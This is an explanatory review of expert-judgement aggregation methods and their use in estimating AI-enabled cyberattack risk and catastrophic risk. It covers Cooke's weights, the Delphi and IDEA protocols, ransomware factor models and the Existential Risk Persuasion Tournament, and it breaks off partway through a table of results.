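In 45 studies completed by 2006, performance weights scored better than equal weights 44 times. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes this comparison for using the same seed questions to set and test the weights, and for measuring success with the same product of scores that determines the weights. Colson and Cooke found a similar advantage in 32 of 33 later studies, again when they tested the weights on the questions used to set them.

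A fair test of performance weights needs questions that weren't used to set them. Analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions of interest, so they calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest, a method called cross-validation. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, a result that chance could easily explain. Using the same approach, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

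Cooke argues that testing his method by leaving out one question at a time is biased against it. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts fit the record equally well, so each deserves half the weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the expert who favours heads look four times as likely to be right. The combined forecast for the missing toss becomes 68% heads, so the tail that occurred gets only 32%. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction. The test always shifts weight towards the experts who did worst on the missing question.

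Colson and Cooke therefore held back a larger share of the seed questions. They set the weights with 80% of the questions in each study, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about 0.001.

The performance-weighted forecasts scored better only because they were narrower. On the held-out questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because calibration scores commonly differ between experts by factors of thousands. An engineer choosing a design may well accept the trade-off, but an analyst of catastrophic risks has more reason to hesitate, since a range that is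 too narrow can exclude the outcome that matters.

Each test also used few questions. A study with ten seed questions leaves two for each test, so a narrow forecast has few chances to miss. Colson and Cooke acknowledge the loss of statistical power but point out that it affects both methods equally. Their result is also an average over studies, and in one, labelled San Diego, equal weights did better at every size of training set.

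Eggstaff and colleagues tried almost every way of splitting the seed questions in 62 studies, which produced 75 million predictions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of them. The number of predictions overstates the amount of evidence, because the splits reuse the same questions many times. But measuring the median's distance from the truth doesn't reward narrowness, so the result answers part of the objection about scoring the method by its own formula.

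A newer criticism is that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. One unexpected event, such as an oil shock, can then push many true answers into the same bin and make every expert look badly calibrated. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them.

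Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. He also calculated that if dependence reduced the effective number of questions in 45 published studies by a factor of between 1.25 and 2, more than 5% of the total weight would move between experts in 29–44% of the studies. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, adding more of the same kind can never make the set worth more than about 15 independent questions.

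Equal weights avoid these problems because the analyst has no weights to estimate. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) notes Bolger and Rowe's objection that choosing weights introduces its own uncertainty. The benefit of weighting probably depends on how much the judges differ in quality. When *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to language models, simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but weighting had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable ones.

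For catastrophic risks, seed questions have the same weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor see in track records on ordinary forecasts. A virologist's estimates of last year's case numbers are weak evidence of whether they can distinguish a 0.1% chance of an engineered pandemic from a 3% chance.

### What forecasts alone can't reveal

Weighting forecasts better can't recover evidence that they don't contain. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin, see only their own result, and forecast whether the coins match. Each says 50%, whichever side their coin shows. Together they have enough information to know the answer, but a pooling rule receives only their forecasts, which are both 50% whether or not the coins match.

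Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, measure how badly a rule can do in such cases by comparing its expected Brier penalty with that of an ideal analyst who knows all the judges' evidence and how it relates to the event. With no limit on how two judges' evidence may be correlated, the worst-case gap between these penalties is at least 0.25 for every rule. Always answering 50% has a worst-case gap of exactly 0.25, so no pooling rule has a better guarantee.

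The guarantee improves greatly if the judges' evidence is conditionally independent, which means that once the state of the world is known, one judge's evidence doesn't help predict the other's. A rule that takes a weighted sum of log-odds, and doesn't require the prior, then has a worst-case gap of at most 0.0255. No rule can get below 0.0234. These are worst cases, and a simple average may do well on an ordinary panel, but an analyst who knows nothing about how the judges' evidence overlaps can't prove that it will.

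A long record of forecasts can reveal some of what a single set hides. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with two calibrated weather forecasters and a period divided into three equal parts:

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Forecaster 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Actual frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

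The last row follows from calibration alone. Forecaster 2 says 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days. Forecaster 1 says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on 1/3 of those days, which means it never rains in the middle third. Both forecasters say 1/3 there, so their mean, median and logarithmic pool are also 1/3.

Unlike in this example, many different patterns of rain usually fit the same calibrated forecasts, so Guo and colleagues can only calculate what a decision-maker is guaranteed whichever pattern is true. Their method also needs forecasters with a record of good calibration, and no forecaster has such a record for catastrophes.

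### Asking what other judges will say

An analyst can get more information from a panel by asking each judge an extra question. The simplest example is the "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described in 2017. Each judge gives a probability for an answer and predicts the average probability that the others will give. The method picks the answer whose actual support most exceeds its predicted support.

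Consider the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania:

| Answer | Average probability given | Average prediction of others' probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 75% | −10 points |
| No | 35% | 25% | +10 points |

Averaging the probabilities favours "yes", which is wrong because the capital is Harrisburg. "No" is surprisingly popular, meaning it has more support than people expected.

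The method works because people who know the right answer also know that others will get it wrong. Suppose three quarters of the crowd know only that Philadelphia is a large and famous city. They put "yes" at 80% and expect others to do the same, so their two answers are the same. The remaining quarter know that the capital is Harrisburg. They put "yes" at 20% but expect others to average 60%. Combining the two groups gives the averages in the table, and the difference between those averages comes entirely from the informed minority.

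The method assumes that people who believe they have inside knowledge are usually right. But a minority who believe the same false rumour would expect others to disagree, and their answer could be surprisingly popular too. The method also chooses between answers, so an analyst can't use it to work out whether a disaster has a 1% or a 3% chance.

*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to numerical estimates. Suppose a quantity is the sum of several independent factors, each with an average of zero. Three experts all see a common factor worth +5, and each also sees a private factor, worth +1, −2 and +3 respectively. The true total is 7. Each expert adds the two factors they see, so they report 6, 3 and 8. Averaging the reports gives 5.7, and adding them gives 17 because the sum counts the common factor three times.

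Now the analyst asks the first expert to predict the second expert's report. The first expert knows the common factor but not the second's private factor, so the best prediction is 5. Subtracting 5 from each report gives the three private factors, and adding these to the common factor, counted once, gives exactly 7. Without this question, when the panel is large, no rule based on the reports can guarantee more than a negligible improvement over ignoring them.

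Frongillo and colleagues also calculate how many questions an analyst needs. They define the error as the share of the avoidable squared error that remains in the worst case. With n experts and d questions in total, the smallest error that any scheme can guarantee is

$$1-\frac{d}{n}$$

With ten experts, five well-chosen questions can remove half of the avoidable error, and ten questions can remove all of it. Some of these questions ask experts what others expect a third person to say, and the experts must know how everyone's information is related. Real specialists may be able to make a prediction about one colleague, but most probably can't make long chains of such predictions.

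## How cybersecurity specialists are asked for probabilities

The probabilities that go into a pooling rule depend partly on how an analyst asks for them. If specialists discuss a question in an open meeting, the most senior person may speak first and pull everyone else towards their figure. If they answer separately and the analyst averages the replies, nobody finds out if two of them read the question differently. The procedures in this section are meant to give specialists the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree.

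### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method for military purposes. Koessler and Schuett (2023) describe how it works in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. An organiser sends questions to a panel of anywhere from a handful to more than a hundred members. Each member answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and members can revise their answers. This repeats until the panel agrees or the answers stop changing, usually after two to four rounds.

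Because nobody knows who said what, members can drop a bad answer without embarrassment, and they have to judge an argument without knowing whether a famous colleague made it.

The Delphi method has a fairly good record on questions whose answers are already known or soon will be. Koessler and Schuett cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, which found that Delphi panels were usually more accurate than averaged individual answers or unstructured group discussion. The size of the benefit may depend on how much detail members exchange between rounds and how much they know about the subject and forecasting.

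Only one study seems to have checked a Delphi panel's forecasts over decades. Its participants judged whether 18 scenarios for the American mental health profession would come true over 30 years, and they were right about 14. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 1.5% of the time, but this is a weak comparison because some of the scenarios may have been easy to predict. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi method to AI companies but warn against taking its results at face value, since unprecedented events are especially hard to forecast.

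### The IDEA protocol

Most recent work on AI and cyberattacks uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a form of Delphi that suits panels that meet online.

| Step | What happens | Problem it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Each expert studies the material and gives a first answer alone | Copying the first or most senior speaker |
| Discuss | The experts compare answers and reasons, with a facilitator | Misread questions, and evidence that only one person knows |
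| Estimate | Each expert gives a second answer alone | Pressure to agree in front of others |
| Aggregate | The analyst combines the second answers with a formula | A forced consensus that hides disagreement |

In the IDEA protocol, experts use discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments. A traditional Delphi panel may continue until it agrees, but in IDEA the analyst leaves any remaining disagreement in the data.

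The protocol also divides each numerical question into four. Suppose the question is how likely a certain kind of attack is to succeed. The expert answers:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

An expert who starts with a best guess tends to stay close to it when choosing a range. Thinking about the extremes first encourages the expert to look for reasons why the answer might be low or high. The fourth question is meant to reduce overconfidence. When an analyst asks for a range that is 90% certain to contain the truth, most people give one that is much too narrow. It is easier for them to choose a range and then say how confident they are that it contains the truth.

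An expert's stated confidence in a range can change the result a lot. Suppose two experts both give a range of 30% to 60% and a best guess of 45%, but one is 60% confident in the range and the other is 90% confident. If the analyst models their uncertainty as a bell curve, the first expert's 95% range runs from about 10% to 80%, and the second expert's runs from about 27% to 63%.

In a 2016 study of the protocol, Hanea and colleagues found that experts' answers became more accurate after the discussion step. In the standard guide to the protocol, Hemming and colleagues write that the four-step question also reduces systematic errors in how confident experts are. These results come from questions with known answers, so they may not carry over to attacks that nobody has yet seen.

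### A pilot on one step of an attack

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the protocol on one step of an imagined cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware, and uses it to steal data or money or to demand a ransom. The panel estimated the probability that the group would succeed in developing and deploying the malware, assuming the phishing had worked. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put that probability at 25% for a group without AI.

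The experts then had to imagine AI systems of increasing skill. To define these skill levels, Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each challenge, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues picked five challenges, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if that challenge were the hardest its AI system could solve. The experts gave a single probability each time instead of answering all four questions.

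Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI, of whom 11 accepted and nine attended a two-hour online workshop. They split the nine into two groups, because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's views, and put people from the same organisation in different groups. The experts spent 15 minutes on each challenge: seven and a half reading about it and giving a first estimate, five discussing it, and two and a half revising their estimates.

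Two of the nine experts turned out to have misread the question, so Murray and colleagues excluded their answers. Two others left after the first hour. The results therefore cover seven experts for the first two challenges and five (three in Group A and two in Group B) for the last three. The table shows the average of each group's second estimates, calculated from the published answers.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI system can solve | Group A | Group B | Gap (percentage points) |
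|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

The two groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but the groups nearly agreed about the weakest AI system and disagreed widely about the strongest. Group A thought the strongest system would make success almost three times as likely as the 25% baseline, while Group B thought it would be about one and a half times as likely.

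Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the AI systems available at the time, and 40–65% with a system that could solve all of Cybench. For the hardest of the five challenges, one group's average falls below the 40–65% range and the other's above it, so the combined figure is a middle position that neither group held.

Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI system that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the challenges were tidy, isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. It also thought criminals would need a rare skill to get good work out of an AI system.

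In the published answers for the four-hour challenge, Group A's first estimates were 40%, 55% and 60%, and after discussion they were 55%, 60% and 60%. The two members of Group B began at 32% and 35% and both finished at 33%. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' average estimates from 18 points to 25. The five final answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five. A third round, in which each group read the other's reasons, might have shown whether either group could persuade the other.

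Murray and colleagues conclude that more capture-the-flag challenges would not settle the disagreement, because both groups already knew that the imagined system could solve them but disagreed about what that implies. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without an AI system, would test the implications more directly.

The pilot also exposed problems with the question. Experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the challenge every time or only once in several attempts (as pass@k measures). Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate at each step, because the challenges came in order of difficulty.

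### Splitting a ransomware attack into factors

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from one step of an attack to whole attacks. It modelled nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Human specialists estimated the effect of AI in only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts.

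The attackers in the ransomware scenario are groups of about ten people with around $1 million in resources. They break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy and encrypt the firms' data, and demand payment. Murray and colleagues divided the risk into ten factors:

- two frequencies, which are the number of groups and the number of attacks each group attempts in a year
- six probabilities, which are the chances of getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, spreading through the network, disabling the firm's systems and getting paid
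- two costs, which are the ransom and the firm's recovery costs.

Before considering AI, Murray and colleagues set a baseline for each factor from incident reports, statistics and case studies, and a specialist reviewed it. The baselines for the six probabilities were 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and about 30%. Multiplied together, they come to about 3.3%, so roughly one attempt in 30 would end in a payment. (This ignores steps that almost always succeed.)

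AI could make attackers get paid at most about 30 times as often, and only by making all six steps certain to succeed. The number of groups, the number of attempts and the costs have no such limit, and Murray and colleagues found that their experts disagreed much more about these quantities than about the probabilities.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-offs in how finely to divide a risk. Small factors are easier to think about, and they show where AI would make the most difference and where a defence would help most. But a detailed model can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen.

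### Fifty estimates from each specialist

For the ransomware panel, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. The levels for each factor were defined by tasks from either Cybench or BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. Each estimate included a best guess, a range, a confidence level and a written reason.

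The experts worked on these in their own time over weeks or months. Between the first and second rounds, they met in an online workshop run by superforecasters, who questioned their reasoning. The experts also received advice on forecasting and did simple calibration exercises. The phrase "the hardest task a system can solve" had been ambiguous in the pilot, so the instructions defined it as a task that the system solves more than nine times out of ten, while usually failing on anything harder.

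The workshop discussion shows why it helps to estimate factors separately. Some experts expected AI to bring in new criminal groups by lowering the skill needed. Others replied that skill is not the main barrier to entering ransomware. New entrants need a reputation, and at least one ransomware service had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could also allow more attacks by saving time on the technical work, but groups might hold back to avoid attention.

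The experts were also unsure whether an AI system that excels at coding would be any better at extracting money. Attackers already set their demands according to what a firm can afford, and some firms have a policy on whether to pay. An expert could therefore expect AI to greatly improve the technical steps but barely change the size of the ransom, and a single question about total losses would not separate these two effects.

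### From factors to a distribution of losses

In simplified form, the expected annual loss is the number of groups times the attempts per group, the probability of success and the damage from each successful attack:

$$L=N\times A\times P\times D$$

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, 120 groups make 12 attempts each, 6% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $240,000. The expected loss rises to $20.7 million, an increase of 107%, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

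Four modest-looking changes have more than doubled the total. Errors compound in the same way, so an expert who overestimates each of the four factors by 20% will estimate about twice the correct loss, although none of the four answers looks badly wrong.

The experts gave ranges, so the model also has to carry their uncertainty through the multiplication. Murray and colleagues did this in four steps:

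1. For each expert, factor and level of AI capability, they fitted a curve to the best guess, range and stated confidence.
2. They picked one expert at random.
3. They drew one value for every factor from that expert's curves and combined the values into an annual loss.
4. They repeated the second and third steps many times and collected the results.

This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fitted beta distributions. For quantities, they used a related curve called the PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

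$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

Suppose the curve for the damage from an attack has a minimum of $100,000, a most likely value of $300,000 and a maximum of $2.5 million. The mean is about $633,000, more than twice the most likely value. The difference matters because experts asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, while the expected loss depends on the mean.

Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time keeps each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert thinks that AI will double all four factors, and another thinks that it will change nothing. The first expects losses to rise sixteenfold, so the average of the two forecasts is an 8.5-fold rise. Averaging their answers factor by factor would instead raise each factor by half and losses about fivefold. The simulation averages the experts' overall forecasts, which amounts to an equally weighted linear pool of their loss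 distributions.

In the ransomware results, more than three quarters of the simulated losses were below the mean increase in risk. A minority of very large losses pulled the mean up, as high estimates do in any linear pool.

The distribution shows how uncertain the experts are about the average annual loss, but not how much losses might vary from year to year, so it can miss a rare attack that costs a hundred times the usual amount. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling extreme losses separately. They also advise against using any of their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

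### Small panels and tired experts

Both panels were convenience samples, made up of whoever was willing and available. About four in five specialists approached for the ransomware panel did not take part, and those who did may have been unusually worried about AI or interested in it. The pool of specialists is also small. One member of the pilot panel co-wrote the pilot study, and three co-wrote the ransomware study.

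With so few people, the result can depend on who is on the panel. In the pilot, the five experts who judged the hardest challenge gave an average of 58%. Replacing one expert who held Group A's view with one who held Group B's would have lowered the average to about 51%. Murray and colleagues reply that Delphi studies often have small panels because leading experts are hard to recruit. They quote a 2005 paper in support of small expert samples, though according to the same paper, panels of fewer than ten are rare.

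The ransomware study also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the rest of the group's, since being far from the group is some reason to be less sure. Murray and colleagues measured this with a correlation that would be 1 if an expert's range always widened as their distance from the group grew. It measures consistency with the group, not accuracy. The nine scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges at all.

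Fatigue is another likely source of error. Each expert had to make fifty estimates of four numbers each, or 200 numbers, in each of two rounds. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value only a third as large. Another gave the same answer for one factor at all five levels of AI capability, which may reflect either haste or a considered view that AI makes no difference to that factor.

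Murray and colleagues tried to limit the burden on experts by spreading the work over a longer period. They also skipped steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, because AI can't raise their success rate much. A single scenario can still take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios.

A baseline figure can bias the answers, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the pilot, several estimates for the easiest challenge were within one percentage point of the 25% baseline. Murray and colleagues tested a related worry, that experts who review a finished model will simply approve it. They gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved one person and three planted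 errors, and it doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

### Factors that rise together

For each step in the model, the experts estimate the probability of success assuming that the previous step succeeded. Since an attack fails if any step fails, success at one step means that all the earlier ones succeeded too. Multiplying these conditional probabilities therefore gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds, even if the steps are not independent.

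When experts estimate the chance of success at a later step, though, they have to account for the attacker having succeeded at the earlier ones. Suppose half of all firms have weak defences, and attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time against them. The other half have strong defences, and attackers succeed at each step only 10% of the time. The chance of success at the first step is 50%. Nine out of ten attackers who get past it are inside a weakly defended firm, so the chance of success at the second step is 82%, and the chance of completing both is 41%. An expert who forgot the condition and pictured an average firm would estimate 50% for each step, which gives only a 25% chance of completing both.

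The model has no such protection for its other factors. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably want to attempt them, but the simulation draws the two factors separately. Suppose an expert thinks AI is equally likely to double both the number of attackers and their success rate or to change neither. Each factor rises by half on average, so separate draws give an average multiplier of 2.25. The correct multiplier is 2.5, because the two factors double together or not at all. The error grows when more factors rise together.

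Murray and colleagues accept that their model leaves out this connection, but reply that linking every factor to every other would be too complex for a first attempt. Stating the level of AI capability in each question removes part of the problem, because experts no longer have to guess how good the AI system is. But they may still be unsure how useful a system of that level would be to criminals.

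### Benchmark tasks as stand-ins for attacks

The estimates depend on the assumption that any system that solves one task also solves all the easier ones. Real systems don't always follow this pattern. One OpenAI coding agent solved five BountyBench tasks, which Murray and colleagues had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. To place the agent on their scale, they added up these ranks, which gave 113, and found how many tasks they could count from the easiest before the ranks added up to more than that. The first 14 ranks add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

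The agent had in fact failed 12 of those 14 tasks and solved three harder ones, so experts who estimated the effect of a system at that level were imagining a different system from the one that existed. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. They also note that their results for current systems were probably out of date, because the BountyBench leaderboard did not include newer models.

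A benchmark of technical puzzles also provides little evidence about some of the ten factors. Neither benchmark measures social engineering, and many experts found it hard to use a coding task to estimate the chance that a firm would pay a ransom. For such factors, the experts were mostly estimating how far skill at one kind of work carries over to another.

The model also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI system, and it leaves out new defences that firms might adopt in response. Both choices raise the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues reply that determined attackers can currently get around the safeguards on most models, and that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They say analysts could add a factor for safeguards later. For example, if only half of attackers could get past the safeguards, the extra risk from AI would fall by about half.

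Their main defence of benchmarks is that the alternatives are worse for assessing future systems. Uplift studies measure only existing systems, and nobody could run a realistic one on state espionage. A benchmark task lets experts consider a system that no one has built yet. The nuclear industry has long relied on expert judgement for similar reasons.

### Checking the estimates against real losses

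Nobody has yet scored these estimates against outcomes, and the results are harder to check than a weather forecast. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are still easier to prove wrong than words. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses stay flat, the model is probably wrong somewhere, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase would fit almost any result. They also argue that specific figures let experts find exactly where they disagree, as the two groups in the pilot did.

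Total losses are an imprecise test, however, because they change for reasons unrelated to AI. One historical example in the ransomware study is LockBit, a service that supplied ransomware to other criminals. Criminals used it in about 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023, and victims paid about $91 million, or about $53,000 per attack. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024. The average payment to groups that used it was about $30,000 that year and about $5,000 in 2025.

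If AI had doubled the number of successful attacks over a period when the average payment fell from $30,000 to $5,000, total payments would still have fallen by two thirds. An analyst who looked only at the total could wrongly conclude that AI had made no difference. Comparing each factor with its own data would avoid this mistake and give several chances to catch an error instead of one.

The data for such a comparison are hard to get. Attackers publicise their successes and say little about failed attempts, so the chance of success at each step is mostly guesswork even without AI. Firms can report only the attacks they detect, and some don't disclose them, to protect their reputation. Companies that investigate attacks hold better records. A 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, including data from Google's threat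 intelligence teams. The study used these cases to identify common types of attack, then estimated how far AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps. Murray and colleagues suggest that access to similar private data would improve their baselines.

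## Expert panels and tournaments on catastrophic risk

The ransomware panel had nine members, who estimated one factor of an attack at a time. Other researchers have asked much larger panels broader questions, such as how likely humanity is to die out by 2100. The larger size lets them compare groups with different kinds of knowledge. The best-known of these projects has run long enough for its organisers to score some of the forecasts.

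### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (One summary, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swaps the two figures.) The 172 questions covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and ranged from events in the next two years to the fate of humanity by 2100.

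Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. Next, they joined mixed teams, and finally they read another team's account of its reasoning. They could revise their forecasts along the way.

The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others. A persuasive explanation can be wrong, so in their earlier plan for such tournaments, Karger and colleagues proposed judging explanations by how they change readers' Brier scores. Suppose an explanation leads a reader to lower a forecast from 30% to 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.04, and the writer gains 0.05. If it does happen, the reader's score worsens from 0.49 to 0.64, and the writer loses 0.15.

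The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. For extinction, the ratios were similar, with the experts' median about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Participants who were more worried about one risk also tended to be more worried about the others, which suggests that both general outlook and knowledge of each subject shaped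 their answers.

*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a plan to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill and produce agreement on good predictions, but few people changed their minds. In comments under the announcement, several participants partly blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were no longer fresh. That participant's team was a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up calls, because comment threads seemed too slow for such complicated subjects.

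The experts were also an unusual sample, and the organisers did not claim that they represented their fields. About 42% of the experts, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

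Another commenter noted that the confidence intervals for the medians were narrow. For the total risk of extinction, the top of each group's 95% interval was only two to five times the bottom. Such an interval estimates only how much the median would change with another sample of similar people, and the median could be much further than that from the truth.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

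Nobody can pay a prize today for a correct forecast about 2100, so reciprocal scoring pays forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. In the basic design, an organiser randomly assigns skilled forecasters to two teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median. The prize shrinks with the square of the error, and the organiser can pay it within days. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that, if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose.

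They could also converge on a different answer. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Each can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three answers are stable, because anyone who gives a different answer from the others loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the serious modelling, they have to do it too to win.

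For this reason, Karger and colleagues want to recruit superforecasters who care about their reputations and to require visible contributions to team debates. They would also keep team membership anonymous, so friends on opposite teams can't agree on an answer in advance.

Private information is harder to deal with. A forecaster who finds a brilliant article in an obscure language may ignore it, because the other team probably hasn't read it. Karger and colleagues reply that this is unlikely with large teams. If each of the other team's 50 members has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument is weaker for rarer knowledge. If each member has only a 1% chance, they all miss the article 61% of the time, and a forecaster who wants the prize should mostly disregard it.

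Even honest and hard-working forecasters can lean too far towards received opinion. In the model behind the method, a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π does best to report

$$f=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\pi}\,E[\theta]+\frac{\pi}{\alpha+\pi}\,E[\bar f]$$

where E[θ] is her best estimate of the truth and E[f̄] is her best estimate of the others' average forecast. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters share no starting opinion. The two estimates are then equal, and she reports what she believes.

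Suppose everyone has read a published estimate of 10 and also has some private evidence that is equally reliable. Anna's evidence points to 20, so her best estimate is 15. She expects the others' evidence to average 15 too, but she knows they will also give weight to the published figure. If uncertainty follows a bell curve and everyone cares equally about the truth and the prize, her best report is 13.3. If everyone cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best report is 10.9, which barely reflects her own evidence.

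Published estimates of existential risk could pull participants' forecasts towards the same number. Karger and colleagues wanted participants to compare their forecasts with outside benchmarks, including the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known figures.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions with known answers, randomly assigning forecasters to different ways of scoring. Those scored on predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This shows that the method can motivate careful work on questions that people can research in the ordinary way. On a question about 2100, though, forecasters may share a misconception that no outcome will correct, so two teams that agree may both be wrong.

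In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. This doesn't necessarily mean the lower estimates are better. People often assume that others think as they do, so participants whose own estimates are close to the group's median will tend to predict it better. Suppose the median is 1% and each participant's prediction of it is halfway between their own estimate and the true median. A participant who believes 1% predicts the median perfectly, while one who believes 20% predicts 10.5%. If the median had been 20%, the second participant would have predicted it perfectly.

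### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how participants did. Four of the questions concerned progress in AI, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
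|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
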